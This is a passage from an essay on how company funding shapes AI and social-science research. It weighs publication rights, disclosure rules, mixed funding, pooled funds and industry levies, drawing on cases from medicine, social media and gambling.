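Funded researchers do publish unflattering results. The AI Safety Fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped create, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. An OpenAI model outscored most of the expert virologists who took the test, which raises concern that such models could help people make biological weapons. Stanford researchers were also among those who lowered OpenAI's score in the transparency index, although OpenAI has supported Stanford's work on comparing models. Companies evidently do not control what these groups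 conclude. But these examples reveal little about whether companies avoid funding certain projects, because a project that no company would fund produces no paper.

The most practical argument for accepting company money is that the research may not happen without it. Now that NSF makes so few awards in the social sciences, a psychologist who studies teenagers and chatbots may have to choose between OpenAI's $5 million and nothing. Accepting is reasonable for a professor with one doctoral student to support, but it is more dangerous for the field, because if every psychologist makes the same choice, OpenAI's reviewers will have decided which effects on teenagers anyone studies. A few grants on the same subject from other funders would reduce that danger far more than stricter terms in OpenAI's contracts.

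### Safeguards and how well they have worked

Publication rights matter most when a researcher finds a danger. In 1996 the drug maker Apotex ended trials run by Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, and threatened to sue her if she told patients about risks she believed she had found. She had signed a confidentiality clause, and the University of Toronto was then discussing a large donation from the company. The university and its teaching hospitals later agreed to refuse clauses that would stop researchers from warning patients. A similar rule for AI would have barred OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers, which required the company's approval for academic papers, but it would allow OpenAI's children's network.

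A right to publish doesn't protect researchers from what a company does before they see the data. Academics in Meta's 2020 election project registered their plans in advance, and an independent observer watched the work. But every experiment still needed Meta's approval, and the observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which readers learned about only after publication. In Social Science One, an earlier scheme, researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data. After publishing several papers, they discovered that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing. AI evaluators who accept a company's logs need a way to check them, such as running some of the same queries through ordinary accounts.

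Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but it works poorly when it relies on researchers' own declarations. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the papers had a company tie, but only 20 per cent mentioned one anywhere. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Editors with company ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had academic editors, and the published versions disclosed none of these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that the cause is lax habits rather than deceit.

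Disclosure rules are stronger in American medicine, where drug and device companies have had to report their payments to doctors since 2013. The government publishes the reports, so anyone can check a doctor's declaration against the company's figures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a shared database of conflicts of interest across journals and penalties that include retraction. Even without a law, AI companies could start by publishing a list of every academic they pay and the amount.

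Mixed funding may also help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by companies and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. The trials with mixed funding may have studied less promising treatments, so funding may not explain the whole gap.

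A pooled research fund needs a manager that will last. The AI Safety Fund lost its neutral manager after less than two years, and control passed to the funders' own association. There is no published sign that the fund's choices changed, but researchers can no longer say that an outsider makes them. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, has done better. It has drawn roughly equal support from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. In 2000 it reanalysed two studies linking air pollution with early death, which industry had challenged, and largely confirmed them. Unlike the AI Safety Fund, the institute had its own staff and public money to balance the industry's. Britain's Alignment Project is closer to that model, since a government institute runs it and its supporters include several companies.

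A levy goes further, because companies can't withdraw from it. Since April 2025 gambling operators in Great Britain have paid between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and a fifth of the money goes to research through UKRI. The levy replaced voluntary donations, which many researchers had distrusted, but it is too new to judge the research. Italy has had a levy on drug companies for longer. They pay 5 per cent of what they spend on promotion to doctors into a fund, and the national medicines agency uses part of it for independent studies. These have included direct comparisons between drugs and work on rare diseases, which companies had little commercial reason to fund. The agency has not invited proposals every year.

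No government appears to have imposed such a levy on AI companies. A 0.1 per cent levy would raise $100 million a year for every $100 billion of their annual revenue, twice the total value of NextGenAI. The companies' say over topics and renewals would pass to a public body. In the United States that body would probably be NSF. Because officials there have already moved research money to other programmes, Congress would have to reserve the levy for independent research and make sure the agency spent it that way.
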